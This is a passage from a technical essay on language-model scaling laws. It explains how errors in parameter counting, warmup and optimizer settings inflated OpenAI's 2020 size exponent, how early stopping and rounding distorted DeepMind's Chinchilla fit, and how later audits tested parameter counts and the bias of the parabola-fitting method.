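On a small budget, a smaller model trained on more text therefore did better because it got further through the warmup. Once budgets were large enough to finish the warmup, the best number of tokens grew only slowly, and nearly all the extra compute went into model size. As a result, the best model size started too low and rose too fast as budgets grew. OpenAI's own paper contains a sign of this. Porian and colleagues point out that in one of its graphs, the best number of updates is close to or below 3,000 for many budgets.

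They set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of model parameters. To check this rule, they trained a model with 108 million parameters using warmups from a quarter of the recommended length to 16 times that length. The loss stayed between 3.53 and 3.55 for warmups up to 8 times the recommended length, then rose to 3.59 at 16 times. OpenAI's fixed warmup would have been more than 14 times the recommended length for this model. With the shorter warmup, the exponent fell to 0.602.

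### Learning rate decay

Porian and colleagues could now test DeepMind's explanation directly. Its premise was sound, since OpenAI's short runs had effectively no learning-rate decay. At the budgets Porian's team used, the best run never took more than 10 billion tokens, and by then a schedule lasting 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent.

The researchers trained about seven models at each budget, each with a cosine schedule that ended exactly when the run did. The exponent fell from 0.602 to 0.571. DeepMind had correctly predicted a drop, but this one was less than a tenth of the gap between 0.835 and 0.497, and the confidence intervals before and after the change meet at 0.59.

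The last row of the table is stronger evidence. For those runs, the researchers went back to a constant learning rate, tuned the other optimizer settings for each model size, and got an exponent of 0.497. Matching the decay had left most of the remaining gap, but now they reached DeepMind's result without any decay. The lack of decay therefore cannot be the main reason OpenAI's exponent was too high.

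DeepMind's measurement of the loss was still correct. Porian and colleagues also found that learning-rate decay lowers the loss substantially, and by more as budgets grow. But at a given budget, decay evidently lowers the loss by similar amounts for models of different sizes, so the best size changes little. A lab training a model for use should therefore match the schedule to the run, but a lab that only wants to find the best model size doesn't need to.

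DeepMind's explanation can still be partly defended, because a learning rate schedule includes the warmup as well as the decay, and the warmup did turn out to matter. Porian and colleagues rejected this reading because DeepMind's supporting experiment varied only the decay and later papers took the claim to be about decay. Their interpretation is fair, though DeepMind's wording is loose enough to include warmup. Even with warmup included, the explanation leaves out the output layer and the batch size.

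### Batch size and the other optimizer settings

OpenAI's fixed batch size left the best small models with only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues looked for better settings in 642 additional short runs. They varied the batch size, the learning rate and a setting called β2, which controls how much of its recent history the optimizer averages over when it scales each update. Smaller batches give noisier measurements, so they need a longer average. The usual β2 of 0.95 worked badly for small batches, and the researchers found a clear trend only after they also tried 0.99 and 0.999.

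The best batch size was about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model, a thirteenth of OpenAI's, and 1.3 million for the largest. It grew roughly as N^0.7, where N is model size, while the best learning rate fell as N^-0.36. OpenAI's single batch size had therefore hurt the smallest models most.

This step could be circular, but that does not seem to explain the result. The researchers tuned each model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio given by the Chinchilla rule, so the settings they found might favour models trained at that ratio. To check, they used losses recorded partway through the tuning runs to estimate what would have happened with ideal settings for every ratio. The exponent moved by less than 0.032, and further away from OpenAI's. The settings also carried over to OpenWebText2, on which they had done no tuning. For their largest model, the predicted batch size and learning rate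 gave a lower loss than the 12 other combinations they tried.

### The raw exponent and the adjusted one

Porian and colleagues also checked the batch-size adjustment that OpenAI had used to lower its exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. They kept their tuned settings, which gave each model a suitable batch size, but restored the long warmup and again left out the output layer. The exponent was 0.717, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.72.

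OpenAI's adjustment had thus worked about as intended, even though its researchers were unsure of the formula behind it. The published rule still reflected the undercounted compute and the long warmup. Another 2020 OpenAI study, led by Tom Henighan, covered several other kinds of data and got results roughly consistent with 0.73. According to Porian and colleagues, Henighan's team tuned its small models better but counted parameters the same way and also used a long warmup. The agreement between the two OpenAI papers was therefore weak support for 0.73, since they shared these faults.

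The faults also barely changed OpenAI's curve of loss against compute. The long warmup and large batches made the small models' losses too high, and leaving the output layer out of the compute count made their compute look too low. In the reproduction these errors almost cancelled, so the faulty and fully corrected setups gave nearly the same curve. Porian and colleagues think this may be a coincidence. A researcher who checked only the predicted loss would not have noticed that the predicted model size was wrong.

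### Deriving OpenAI's exponent from DeepMind's law

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Tim Pearce of Microsoft Research and Jinyeop Song of MIT assumed that DeepMind's loss formula was correct. They then asked what exponent OpenAI would have found if it had measured that law with its own way of counting parameters and its own small models. Their main analysis used only published information and needed no training runs.

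They began with the relation between the two counts. In a transformer of width d with l layers, the parameters outside the embeddings number about 12 × l × d². Developers usually make wider models deeper in proportion, so this quantity grows as d³. The embedding table has one row of length d for every token in the vocabulary, so it grows only as d, which is the cube root of d³. Hence

N_total = N + ω × N^(1/3)

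where N here stands for the non-embedding parameters and ω is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the shape of the model. When Pearce and Song fitted this to the models listed in DeepMind's paper and left the power free, it came out at 0.34, very close to one third, with ω at 47,491.

They then put this expression into the loss formula from the first section, in place of the total count:

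L = E + A/(N + ω × N^(1/3))^α + B × (6N/C)^β

C is now the non-embedding compute, 6 × N × D. The model size that minimizes loss at a fixed C no longer follows a power law. Its curve bends on logarithmic axes, so the exponent a researcher finds depends on which part of the curve the experiments cover. Pearce and Song derived a formula for the slope at each point. The table uses this formula with constants from Epoch AI, a research group that had refitted DeepMind's data.

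| Non-embedding parameters | Total parameters | Share in embeddings | Local size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 122 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 10.1 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

Below a million parameters, the slope falls again, towards 0.76 for the smallest models. For very large models, it approaches 0.51, the exponent that the same constants give when all parameters are counted.

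OpenAI's models spanned the whole bend, so Pearce and Song simulated OpenAI's experiment instead of choosing one point. They generated artificial loss curves for 20 models, from 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, found the model with the lowest loss at each compute budget, and fitted a straight line to the results. The exponent was 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's published ones, compared with 0.73 in OpenAI's rule. A law in which parameters and tokens grow about equally can therefore produce an exponent close to OpenAI's when the embeddings are left out and the models are small.

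The same approach explains much of a second disagreement. OpenAI had found that loss falls as C^-0.057, while DeepMind's formula implies an exponent of about -0.155 or -0.178, depending on the constants, for the part of the loss above E. When Pearce and Song fitted OpenAI's form, which has no E, to their simulated curves, they got exponents of -0.066 to -0.069, close to OpenAI's result.

Afterwards they trained five tiny models on text from books as a check, ranging from 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. They chose the best learning rate for each and applied no decay. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, while counting only those outside the embeddings gave 0.74. Both exponents came from the same runs, so only the counting method can explain the difference. However, the context was only 16 tokens long, and in models this small most of the parameters are embeddings, which makes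 the effect as large as it can reasonably get.

Pearce and Song also used the tiny models to test DeepMind's explanation, this time counting all parameters throughout. The exponent was 0.46 when they used a single cosine schedule per model, the arrangement closest to OpenAI's. It was 0.49 when they used six run lengths per model, each with its own matched decay, as DeepMind had done. If DeepMind's explanation were right, the exponent should have fallen. A difference of 0.03 means little with only five models, but it doesn't support the idea that mismatched decay had pushed the exponent up to 0.73. Using one learning rate for every model, instead of the best one for each, had a larger effect, raising the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58.

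### How the two accounts divide the blame

The two teams worked independently and published within weeks of each other. Both found that OpenAI's parameter count distorted its result, that matching learning-rate decay to training length is unnecessary for finding the exponent, and that small models need their own learning rates. Their corrected parameter counts are the same in practice, since each adds one vocabulary-sized matrix to OpenAI's figure. Porian and colleagues include the output layer because it uses compute, while Pearce and Song argue that embeddings are useful to the model and should count toward its size.

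Researchers disagree about how much else went wrong. Pearce and Song call the count, combined with small models, the primary cause and expect other differences to matter less. In experiments on RefinedWeb by Porian and colleagues, the count accounts for a fall of 0.13 in the exponent, the warmup for 0.10 and the optimizer settings for about 0.10, so the count is the largest single cause but well under half of the total.

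Part of this disagreement arises because the two groups tried to explain different numbers. Porian and colleagues tried to explain the raw 0.88, which includes the batch-size problem, while Pearce and Song had less to account for because they started from 0.73, from which OpenAI had already removed most of that problem. Porian and colleagues also say that Pearce and Song arrive near 0.73 rather than 0.88 because they missed the warmup.

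The effect of the warmup is harder to settle. In the simulation, the count alone is enough to raise the exponent to 0.74 or more, so the warmup isn't needed to explain the 2020 result. In the training runs, the count and the warmup together produced 0.717. Both results could hold if the two faults overlap, so that fixing either one removes some of the other's effect. The share of the error that Porian and colleagues attribute to each fault also depends on the order of the corrections. Tuning the optimizer lowered the exponent by 0.105 when they did it last, but by 0.118 with the other two faults still in place. An obvious test would be to recount their tuned runs with the short warmup, leaving out the output layer. That would isolate the effect of the count, and it would need no new training because they have released their data.

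The rule that labs actually used had an exponent of 0.73, and the parameter count is the most likely main cause of its error. Experiments show that the warmup also contributed, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Later summaries tend to list more causes. For example, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) credits all three corrections with moving the exponent from 0.88 to 0.50, which is accurate only for the raw exponent.

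Neither team could examine OpenAI's own runs because the raw data from 2020 is not public, so *Practical Scaling Laws* uses 238 data points from Porian and colleagues' experiments instead. The diagnosis therefore rests on reconstructions. They are convincing because they reproduce OpenAI's numbers, both raw and adjusted, and because two very different methods point to the same fault.

### A sound correction with a mistaken diagnosis

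Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind got the exponent roughly right but misunderstood why OpenAI had got it wrong. Their experiments differed from OpenAI's in several ways at once, and the differences that mattered were among those they did not stress. They counted embeddings in both parameters and compute, but mentioned this only in an appendix, where they said that embeddings contribute little in large models. They also trained much larger models than OpenAI had.

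Using larger models would by itself have removed most of these problems. As models grow, the output layer becomes a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and performance depends less on the exact optimizer settings. DeepMind listed its larger models as a second difference from OpenAI, citing the slight bend in its results, and this was closer to the real cause than the explanation it put first.

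Chinchilla's better performance at the same compute budget supported the new split between parameters and tokens, but it didn't show why the old split was wrong. Testing the diagnosis meant reproducing the wrong answer with small models and changing one thing at a time. A lab that already had a working rule had little practical reason to do that.

Researchers who accepted DeepMind's wrong diagnosis would have trained a separate run for every combination of model and budget. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, this took 3.0 × 10^20 FLOPs, twice the 1.5 × 10^20 needed when one run per model could serve several budgets. They could also have kept using the parameter count that had caused much of the error. Pearce and Song list several studies published after DeepMind's paper, including DeepSeek's, that still measured size or compute without the embeddings.

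## The fitting error inside the Chinchilla paper

The Chinchilla paper had an error of its own. In Approach 3, where DeepMind fitted one loss formula to all its runs, the fitting software stopped before it found the best constants. Outside researchers reconstructed the data from one of the paper's figures and reported the problem in April 2024, two years after the paper appeared.

### Warning signs in the published numbers

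Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80 percent range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent in Approach 3. The range was 14 times as wide in Approach 1 and 72 times as wide in Approach 2, although Approach 3 reused the runs from both. A few hundred noisy training runs cannot normally determine an exponent to within 0.001.

The range also lay entirely below the ranges for Approaches 1 and 2, and it excluded DeepMind's own estimate for Approach 3, which the paper printed as 0.46 (0.457 before rounding).

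The recommended amounts of training text also differed. For a model the size of GPT-3, Approach 1 implied 21 tokens per parameter and Approach 3 implied 69. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that Approach 3 favoured smaller models and attributed this to their fitting method, which gave less weight to runs that the formula fitted poorly. These were mostly runs with small budgets, so the large runs counted for more, and at large budgets the line of best model sizes bent towards smaller models. This was a reasonable guess because the bend was real, but it could not account for such a narrow range.

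The discrepancy had little effect on Chinchilla itself, because DeepMind chose a model size at the upper end of its estimates for reasons of data and computing efficiency.

### Recovering the runs from a figure

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat Approach 3 for Epoch AI, the research group whose constants appeared in the previous section. Epoch AI had a direct interest in the result because several of its studies relied on DeepMind's constants. They wrote on the group's website that Approach 3 was the most useful of the three because its formula predicts the loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text. The other two approaches only describe the best combination.

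DeepMind had not published its data, but the paper included a scatter plot with one circle per training run. A circle's horizontal position showed the training compute, its vertical position showed the number of parameters, and its colour showed the final loss. The plot was a vector graphic, so the file stored each circle's coordinates and colour as numbers.

The replicators converted the file to a format that a program could read, extracted every circle and used the axis labels to convert its position into compute and model size. These two figures also determine the number of training tokens. To recover the loss, they matched each circle's colour to the scale beside the plot, which had 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5. This limited the precision to about 0.01, or 0.015 for the highest losses.

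The replicators recovered 245 of the "over 400" runs that DeepMind had reported. Five had much higher losses than other runs with similar compute budgets, by up to 70 percent. All five had trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the replicators could not explain the poor results. They left these runs out of the main analysis and fitted the remaining 240.

### The refitted constants

Besiroglu and colleagues refitted DeepMind's formula using the same measure of mismatch and the same grid of starting points. The table compares the results. Its middle column gives DeepMind's constants with more digits, which the replicators later found in the paper's source files.

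| Constant | As printed by DeepMind | DeepMind's fit before rounding | Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (loss of a perfect predictor) | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A (size penalty) | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α (size penalty) | 0.34 | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B (data penalty) | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β (data penalty) | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Size exponent a | 0.46 | 0.457 | 0.513 |

The two constants of the size penalty changed little. The replicators found that the main differences, in E and β, were too large to be due to chance. B increased fivefold, but it is hard to estimate on its own because a higher B can offset a higher β. Its standard error was about 1,300, more than half the estimate.

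The replicators judged each version by its residuals, the gaps between a run's actual loss and the loss the formula predicts. The refit's residuals clustered tightly around zero. DeepMind's printed formula was off by 0.05 on average, several times the error that reading the colours could have introduced. The refit was closer for 90 percent of the runs. Adjusting E removed the average error in DeepMind's formula, but its residuals were still much more spread out than the refit's.

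Besiroglu and colleagues also calculated how much data it would take to get a range as narrow as DeepMind's. They drew 4,000 random samples from their 240 runs, refitted the formula to each and got a standard error of 0.018 for the size exponent. The middle 80 percent of a normal distribution spans about 2.6 standard errors, so their range is nearly 0.05 wide, about 50 times as wide as DeepMind's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so a range 50 times narrower would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, which is about 600,000.

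This comparison is slightly unfair to DeepMind. Its refits used random samples of 80 percent of the data, and if no run could appear twice in a sample, this would give a range about half as wide as the one from the replicators' method. DeepMind also had more runs. These two differences could narrow the range by a factor of about 2.6, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

In the first version of their paper, the replicators considered two innocent explanations. DeepMind might have plotted its data incorrectly, making the reconstruction wrong, or it might have fitted losses from many points within each run, giving it hundreds of thousands of observations. They thought the second unlikely because the paper stated that Approach 3 used only final losses. Losses from the same run are also so closely related that, if calculated properly, the extra observations would probably have narrowed the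 range less than tenfold.

### Why the search stopped early

The actual cause was a mismatch between the scale of the fitting loss and the settings of the optimizer, which here means the program that searches for the five constants, not the one that trains the language models. DeepMind used a standard method called L-BFGS, which starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step to lower the loss. It stops when either the slope of the loss or the improvement from the latest step falls below a preset threshold.

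The equation in the Chinchilla paper sums the mismatch over all runs, but DeepMind's code averaged it. Although the sum and the average are lowest at the same constants, the average over 400 runs has a slope 400 times gentler. The mismatch for a single run was already tiny, generally below 0.0002, and DeepMind left the optimizer's stopping thresholds at their default values. The optimizer therefore treated the gentle slope as flat and stopped too early. Nobody could have found this error by reading the paper, because the printed equation was correct.

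DeepMind checked that its best starting point was not at the edge of the grid. This was a sensible test of the grid's width, but it could not detect that every search had stopped too early.

Stopping early mattered because E, B and β can compensate for one another. A lower E with a data penalty that shrinks slowly gives almost the same losses as a higher E with a data penalty that shrinks faster. The table shows the sum of E and the data penalty for three amounts of training text.

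| Training tokens | DeepMind's constants before rounding | Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.275 | 2.276 |
| 100 billion | 1.995 | 2.015 |
| 1 trillion | 1.850 | 1.902 |

DeepMind's runs used between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and the two sets of constants predict similar losses over much of that range. The predictions differ more at the larger token counts that a lab would want to extrapolate to. The best split also depends on how fast the data penalty falls, which differs considerably between the two fits even where they predict the same total loss.

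The same fault affected the refits behind the range of 0.454 to 0.455. If each search stopped soon after it started, the result depended more on the starting point and the threshold than on which runs were in the sample. The refits then agreed closely, and DeepMind's researchers mistook this agreement for precision.

Besiroglu and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by deliberately repeating the mistake. When they averaged the fitting loss and kept the default thresholds, they recovered DeepMind's constants from their reconstructed data. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, and it shows that the reconstructed data was close enough to the original for this test.

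This mistake is easy to make. *Skaling* (2026), a paper on scaling-law formulas, warns that optimizers tend to stop too early on this type of problem and that E is especially hard to estimate because the other constants can offset it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) describe the usual practice as running the optimizer with its default settings, and they average the fitting loss. They checked this procedure on four sets of scaling data, including the Chinchilla reconstruction, using a method that can prove how low the fitting loss could go. The standard fits ended between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. Some of that gap may be due to the choice of starting points, since they did not measure the effect of early stopping separately.

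Readers of other scaling studies often lack the information to check for this kind of error. Li and colleagues found that only 28 of the 51 papers they surveyed described the curve-fitting method. Nineteen provided analysis code, and 17 provided the measurements or saved models.

### The rounded exponent

The second error was in how DeepMind reported its results. The fitted value of β was 0.2849, but the paper gave it as 0.28. This looks harmless, but β is the power to which the formula raises the number of training tokens, and that number is enormous. For a run of 100 billion tokens,

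D^0.2849 / D^0.28 = (10^11)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13

so anyone who uses the printed exponent gets a data penalty about 13 percent too high. The predicted loss rises by 0.04 at 100 billion tokens and by 0.07 at 10 billion. DeepMind's average error on the reconstructed runs was 0.05, so rounding can account for nearly all of it.

Besiroglu and colleagues had first compared their refit with the printed constants, which made DeepMind's fit look worse than it was. In their revised paper they repeated the comparison with the extra digits. They concluded that rounding had caused most of the poor fit they saw in the residuals, but that DeepMind's constants were still significantly worse than theirs. Early stopping still explains the wrong size exponent and the narrow range.

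### How the repaired fit agrees with the other approaches

The refitted size exponent of 0.513 has an 80 percent range of about 0.49 to 0.54, which overlaps with the ranges for Approaches 1 and 2. The recommended model sizes now agree too. The next table shows the best split for each set of constants, calculated with the formulas from the first section and Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

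| Constants | Best model size | Best number of tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| DeepMind, before rounding | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 58 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| Chinchilla as DeepMind trained it | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that DeepMind's constants imply a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The exact figure depends on the budget and the number of digits kept, but it is well above 20 in every case. Early stopping raises the ratio from 18 to 58, and rounding raises it further to 93.

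The result holds with the five unusual runs included. Across all 245 runs, the size exponent was 0.512 and the best ratio was about 26 tokens per parameter. But the fit was much less certain. The standard error of the exponent nearly doubled to 0.032, and B rose to about 12,500 with a standard error of about 62,000.

The agreement shows that DeepMind's three methods give consistent answers when the fitting works properly. It adds little evidence about how language models scale, since all three methods use the same training runs. The refit is also imprecise at larger compute budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues found it compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOPs or more.

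The formula itself may also describe the data poorly, which correcting its constants would not fix. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the reconstructed runs with two methods that do not assume any particular equation. It tested each method on runs held back from the fit and concluded that both were preferable to the Chinchilla formula.

### DeepMind's response

The replicators had asked DeepMind's researchers for the original data before publishing, but said they received no answer until their paper was online. In the first version, dated 17 April 2024, they therefore listed the inconsistencies but could not explain what had caused them, and asked the DeepMind team for clarification.

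Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, soon confirmed on Twitter that the optimizer had stopped too early. In May the replicators revised their paper to include this explanation and the effect of rounding. They attributed all three problems (the poor fit, the narrow range and the conflict with the other approaches) to early stopping "according to the authors", although their own analysis blamed most of the poor fit on rounding.

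DeepMind does not appear to have corrected the paper. The online preprint still gives 1.69, 0.34 and 0.28 in the formula and a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for Approach 3. Someone who reads only the preprint will not learn that one of its authors has acknowledged an error.

There is also no sign that DeepMind has released the data. In January 2026, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* still relied on the 245 points reconstructed from the figure. So did Mlodozeniec and Frei in October 2026, although Frei works at Google DeepMind and Mlodozeniec did the research there as a student. Since researchers inside the company cite the outside reconstruction, an official public version probably does not exist. No outside fit has included the remaining 150 or more runs.

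### Slips in the replication

The replication contained some errors of its own. It gives a figure of 600,000 runs next to the product 240 × 2,116, which is about 508,000. The replicators seem to have mixed two versions of the calculation. With a standard error of 0.018, their range is 46 times as wide as DeepMind's, and 46² is 2,116. Rounding the ratio up to 50 gives a multiplier of 2,500 and a total of 600,000. Either total is more than a thousand times the number of runs DeepMind had.

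In the first version of their paper, Besiroglu and colleagues also rounded their own exponents, which was nearly the same reporting mistake that they later identified in DeepMind's paper. They printed the data penalty as 2,115.2/D^0.37, but a table in the same paper gave the numerator, B, as 2,085.43, and Epoch AI's website gave the exponent, β, as 0.3658. At 100 billion tokens, the printed formula gives a data penalty about 9 percent lower than the more precise constants do.

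*Chinchilla Scaling*, a Shape of Code blog post from late April 2024, reported a potentially more serious problem with the reconstructed data. The vertical axis of DeepMind's plot has no tick marks, so the replicators had estimated its scale from the positions of the text labels. The blogger read the coordinates directly from the original file. The compute values matched the replicators' to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10 percent.

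The blogger had set the scale by a dashed line near the label for 40 billion parameters. When the blogger wrote to the replicators, Besiroglu replied that the line was really at 39.5 or 39.6 billion. The blogger then checked another panel of the figure and got 39.554 billion. But the post still ends with "corrected" coordinates that place the line at exactly 40 billion.

Judging by the numbers in the post, the replicators' scale seems to have been right. The line is 39.241 units below the level for 100 billion parameters. If the line is at 40 billion, each factor of ten on the logarithmic axis is 98.6 units long, which is the blogger's corrected spacing. If it is at 39.554 billion, each factor of ten is 97.4 units long, which is the spacing the replicators had used. Their code labeled the line as 40 billion, which is off by only about 1 percent.

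The choice of scale hardly affects the conclusion. When Shape of Code refitted the formula with the altered model sizes, A rose from 514.0 to 548.5 and B fell from 2,115.2 to 2,113.2. E and both exponents stayed the same to two decimal places.

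## Later audits of the Chinchilla methods

Epoch AI corrected the constants in Approach 3, but it accepted DeepMind's parameter counts and did not test Approach 2. Between September 2025 and October 2026, other teams tested the counts and Approach 2, and one examined whether the training runs determine a unique set of constants.

### Parameter counts that do not match

The Chinchilla paper lists the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the counts from the dimensions. The usual formula adds up the embedding table and, for each layer, four matrices for attention (the part that relates each token to earlier ones) and two larger matrices that process each token separately. All 50 of DeepMind's counts were higher than this formula gives, by 3.6 to 15.2 percent and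 by 7.4 percent on average. DeepMind counted 44 million parameters in the smallest model and 16.2 billion in the largest, while the formula gives 42 million and 15.0 billion.

Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of four reproduced 44 of the 50 figures and cut the largest gap to 8.7 percent. In a model of width d, the standard formula gives 12 × d² parameters for a layer with the usual proportions, and a fifth matrix raises this to 13 × d². The difference is 7.7 percent, close to the average gap. The gap is smaller in small models because the embedding table, which both counts include, makes up more of the total. DeepMind's models may have had a fifth matrix, in which case its counts were right and the standard formula does not apply to them.

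Schaeffer and colleagues then ran Epoch AI's fitting code with all three sets of counts. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. For every tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by about 1.2 with DeepMind's counts and about 0.6 with the standard formula, but the uncertainty is too large to conclude much from the difference. The result supports the repaired version of Approach 3. DeepMind's own constants imply a ratio of roughly 60 to 90, and a recount of this size would not bring that down to 20.

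### Counting errors that would have mattered

To find out how wrong the counts could have been, the team distorted them in four ways and refitted the formula each time.

| Distortion of the parameter counts | Effect on the fit | Effect on the best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every count by the same number | A changes, α stays the same | Moves up or down by the same factor at every budget |
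| Add the same number to every count, or subtract it | α ranges from 0.20 to 0.48 | Rises with compute after adding, falls after subtracting |
| Stretch or compress the differences between models | α falls or rises in proportion | Falls with compute after stretching, rises after compressing |
| Add random errors | All constants become less certain | Drifts higher, with a much wider range |

Multiplying every parameter count by the same constant doesn't change the exponent, because a larger or smaller A offsets it, but it does change the best ratio of tokens to parameters. By the formulas in the first section, counts that are 7.4 percent too low raise that ratio by about 8 percent, from 20 to 21.5. The rule of 20 to 1 survived because the mismatch in DeepMind's counts is close to a constant multiplier.

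Adding or subtracting a fixed number distorts the fit more because it affects small models most. The team subtracted at most about 40 million parameters, which is nearly all of a model with 42 million but a quarter of one percent of a model with 16 billion. The fitted α then drops to 0.20. If β stays at Epoch AI's value of 0.37, as the team found it roughly does, the size exponent rises from 0.51 to about 0.65. OpenAI made roughly this kind of error in 2020 when it left out the vocabulary layers.

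Errors that stretch the range of model sizes can also distort the fit. If models whose true sizes differ by a factor of 10 appear to differ by a factor of 12.6, α is divided by 1.1 and the size exponent rises from 0.51 to 0.54, enough to matter in a long extrapolation.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. Their tests justify this conclusion as far as parameter counts are concerned, but the tests all used the same loss formula, so they could not detect an error in the formula itself.

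### Why a parabola misses the minimum

Approach 2 became the most popular of DeepMind's methods. Czech and colleagues, at the Open Athena AI Foundation and the University of Michigan, list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. At each compute budget, Approach 2 fits a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size and takes the lowest point as the optimal size.

The true curve is not a parabola. Loss rises at a rate that depends on α towards small models and on β towards large ones. If the two exponents are equal, the curve is symmetric and the fitted parabola has its minimum in the right place. If α is larger, the curve is steeper on the small-model side, so the best-fitting parabola has its minimum too far towards large models, and the lab trains on too little text. If β is larger, the error is reversed.

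To isolate this effect, Czech and colleagues calculated noise-free losses from the formula, using DeepMind's printed exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, for 15 model sizes at each of five budgets. When the sizes ran from a sixteenth of the optimum to 16 times the optimum, Approach 2's token recommendation was 5.1 percent too low. With sizes from half to double the optimum, the error was 0.3 percent. When one exponent was three times the other, the errors were 23 percent for the wide range and 1.7 percent for the narrow one. The lowest point moves by the same factor at every budget, so Approach 2 gets the size exponent exactly right but every recommended size wrong by the same percentage.

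A lab also has to guess where the minimum is before it chooses which models to train. If the guess is off, most runs fall on one side of the minimum, and the fitted parabola's lowest point shifts towards them. The team simulated this with equal exponents, which make the loss curve symmetric, and centered every range on three times the optimal number of tokens. The recommended number of tokens was too high at every budget, though the exponent was still correct. The error approaches about 4 percent as the range of model sizes becomes very narrow, and is smaller for wider ranges. Narrowing the range therefore reduces the error from asymmetry but increases the error from a bad guess, so a lab can't remove both by changing the width.

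The exponent itself is wrong if guesses of the best number of tokens get worse as budgets grow. In another simulation, the range of token counts tested was centered on the best number at the smallest budget but drifted to three times the best number at the largest. This tilted the fitted line, so the error increased with extrapolation. Asymmetry and drift can cancel or reinforce each other. In the worst combination, the recommended number of tokens at 10^24 FLOPs was about 35 percent too high, even though the simulated runs had no noise.

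These simulations show that the method is biased, but the bias is usually small for language models. The exponents for text are often close together, and a 5 percent error in model size wastes very little compute.

### The Llama 3 estimate

Czech and colleagues found a larger error when they used real data. Meta had used Approach 2 to plan the biggest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. The team extracted Meta's test runs from a graph, as Epoch AI had done for Chinchilla. Their parabola fit gave a token exponent of 0.5368, which matches the 0.537 Meta reported. They then fitted the whole loss formula to the same runs and extended both results to Meta's compute budget.

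Approach 2 gave about 60 percent more tokens than the full formula did. At this budget, a model with 405 billion parameters gets 15.6 trillion tokens, so the full formula would have given roughly 650 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. By the first section's measure of wasted compute, the difference is 6.5 percent of the budget. The team estimated the cost at $1.4 million, with a 90 percent range of $412,000 to $2.9 million.

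The $1.4 million figure is probably about half what it should be. It assumes that an H100, the NVIDIA chip common in AI training at the time, costs $2 an hour and runs at 50 percent of its peak speed. The wasted compute is 6.5 percent of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, or about 2.5 × 10^24. At $2 an hour, $1.4 million rents 700,000 chip-hours, or 2.5 billion chip-seconds. To do the work in that time, each chip would have to perform about 980 trillion operations per second, which at 50 percent of peak requires a peak of about 1,960 trillion. The H100's peak for dense 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind in training, is about 989 trillion. With that peak, the waste costs about $2.8 million, with a range from roughly $0.8 million to $5.8 million. The 6.5 percent does not depend on the chip's speed.

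That percentage is the gap between two extrapolations, since nobody has trained the alternative model. The simulated biases explain very little of it. When Czech and colleagues generated artificial runs from the formula fitted to Llama 3 and added a strong drift, Approach 2 wasted only 0.2 percent. The rest must come from noise or from how the real runs were distributed. Filtering the data supports this. After the team removed points far to one side of the minimum and budgets where the curve was too flat to locate a minimum, Approach 2 gave nearly the same answer as the full formula.

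The results were less clean for the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, where the waste was 37.9 percent before filtering and still 12.5 percent afterwards, measured against a fit to the unfiltered runs. Such figures depend heavily on which fit is used as the reference. In a separate software check on 217 Chinchilla runs with budgets below 10^21 FLOPs, the team's versions of Approach 3 gave size exponents of 0.56 to 0.57, compared with Epoch AI's 0.513 for 240 runs.

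The problem may be more serious for models that handle more than text, because their exponents tend to differ more. In simulations at Llama 3's compute budget, using Approach 2 wasted 8.0 percent of that budget with a published formula for audio and text, and 10.1 percent with one covering several kinds of data.

### Searching for two constants instead of five

Czech and colleagues' remedy is to fit the whole formula, as in Approach 3, but make the search easier. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is a weighted sum, and ordinary linear regression finds the best E, A and B exactly. The program then only has to search for the two exponents. With 1,024 starting points, it can try 32 values of each exponent, while a search over all five constants could try only four values of each constant. The team calls the method variable projection with non-negative least squares, or VPNLS.

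It also avoids the conditions under which DeepMind's search stopped too early. In one of the team's examples, the fitting loss curved 350 billion times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest, and the flattest directions were almost entirely changes in A and B. A program can settle the exponents and stop before making any progress on A and B. Searching over only the exponents reduced the ratio to 11.

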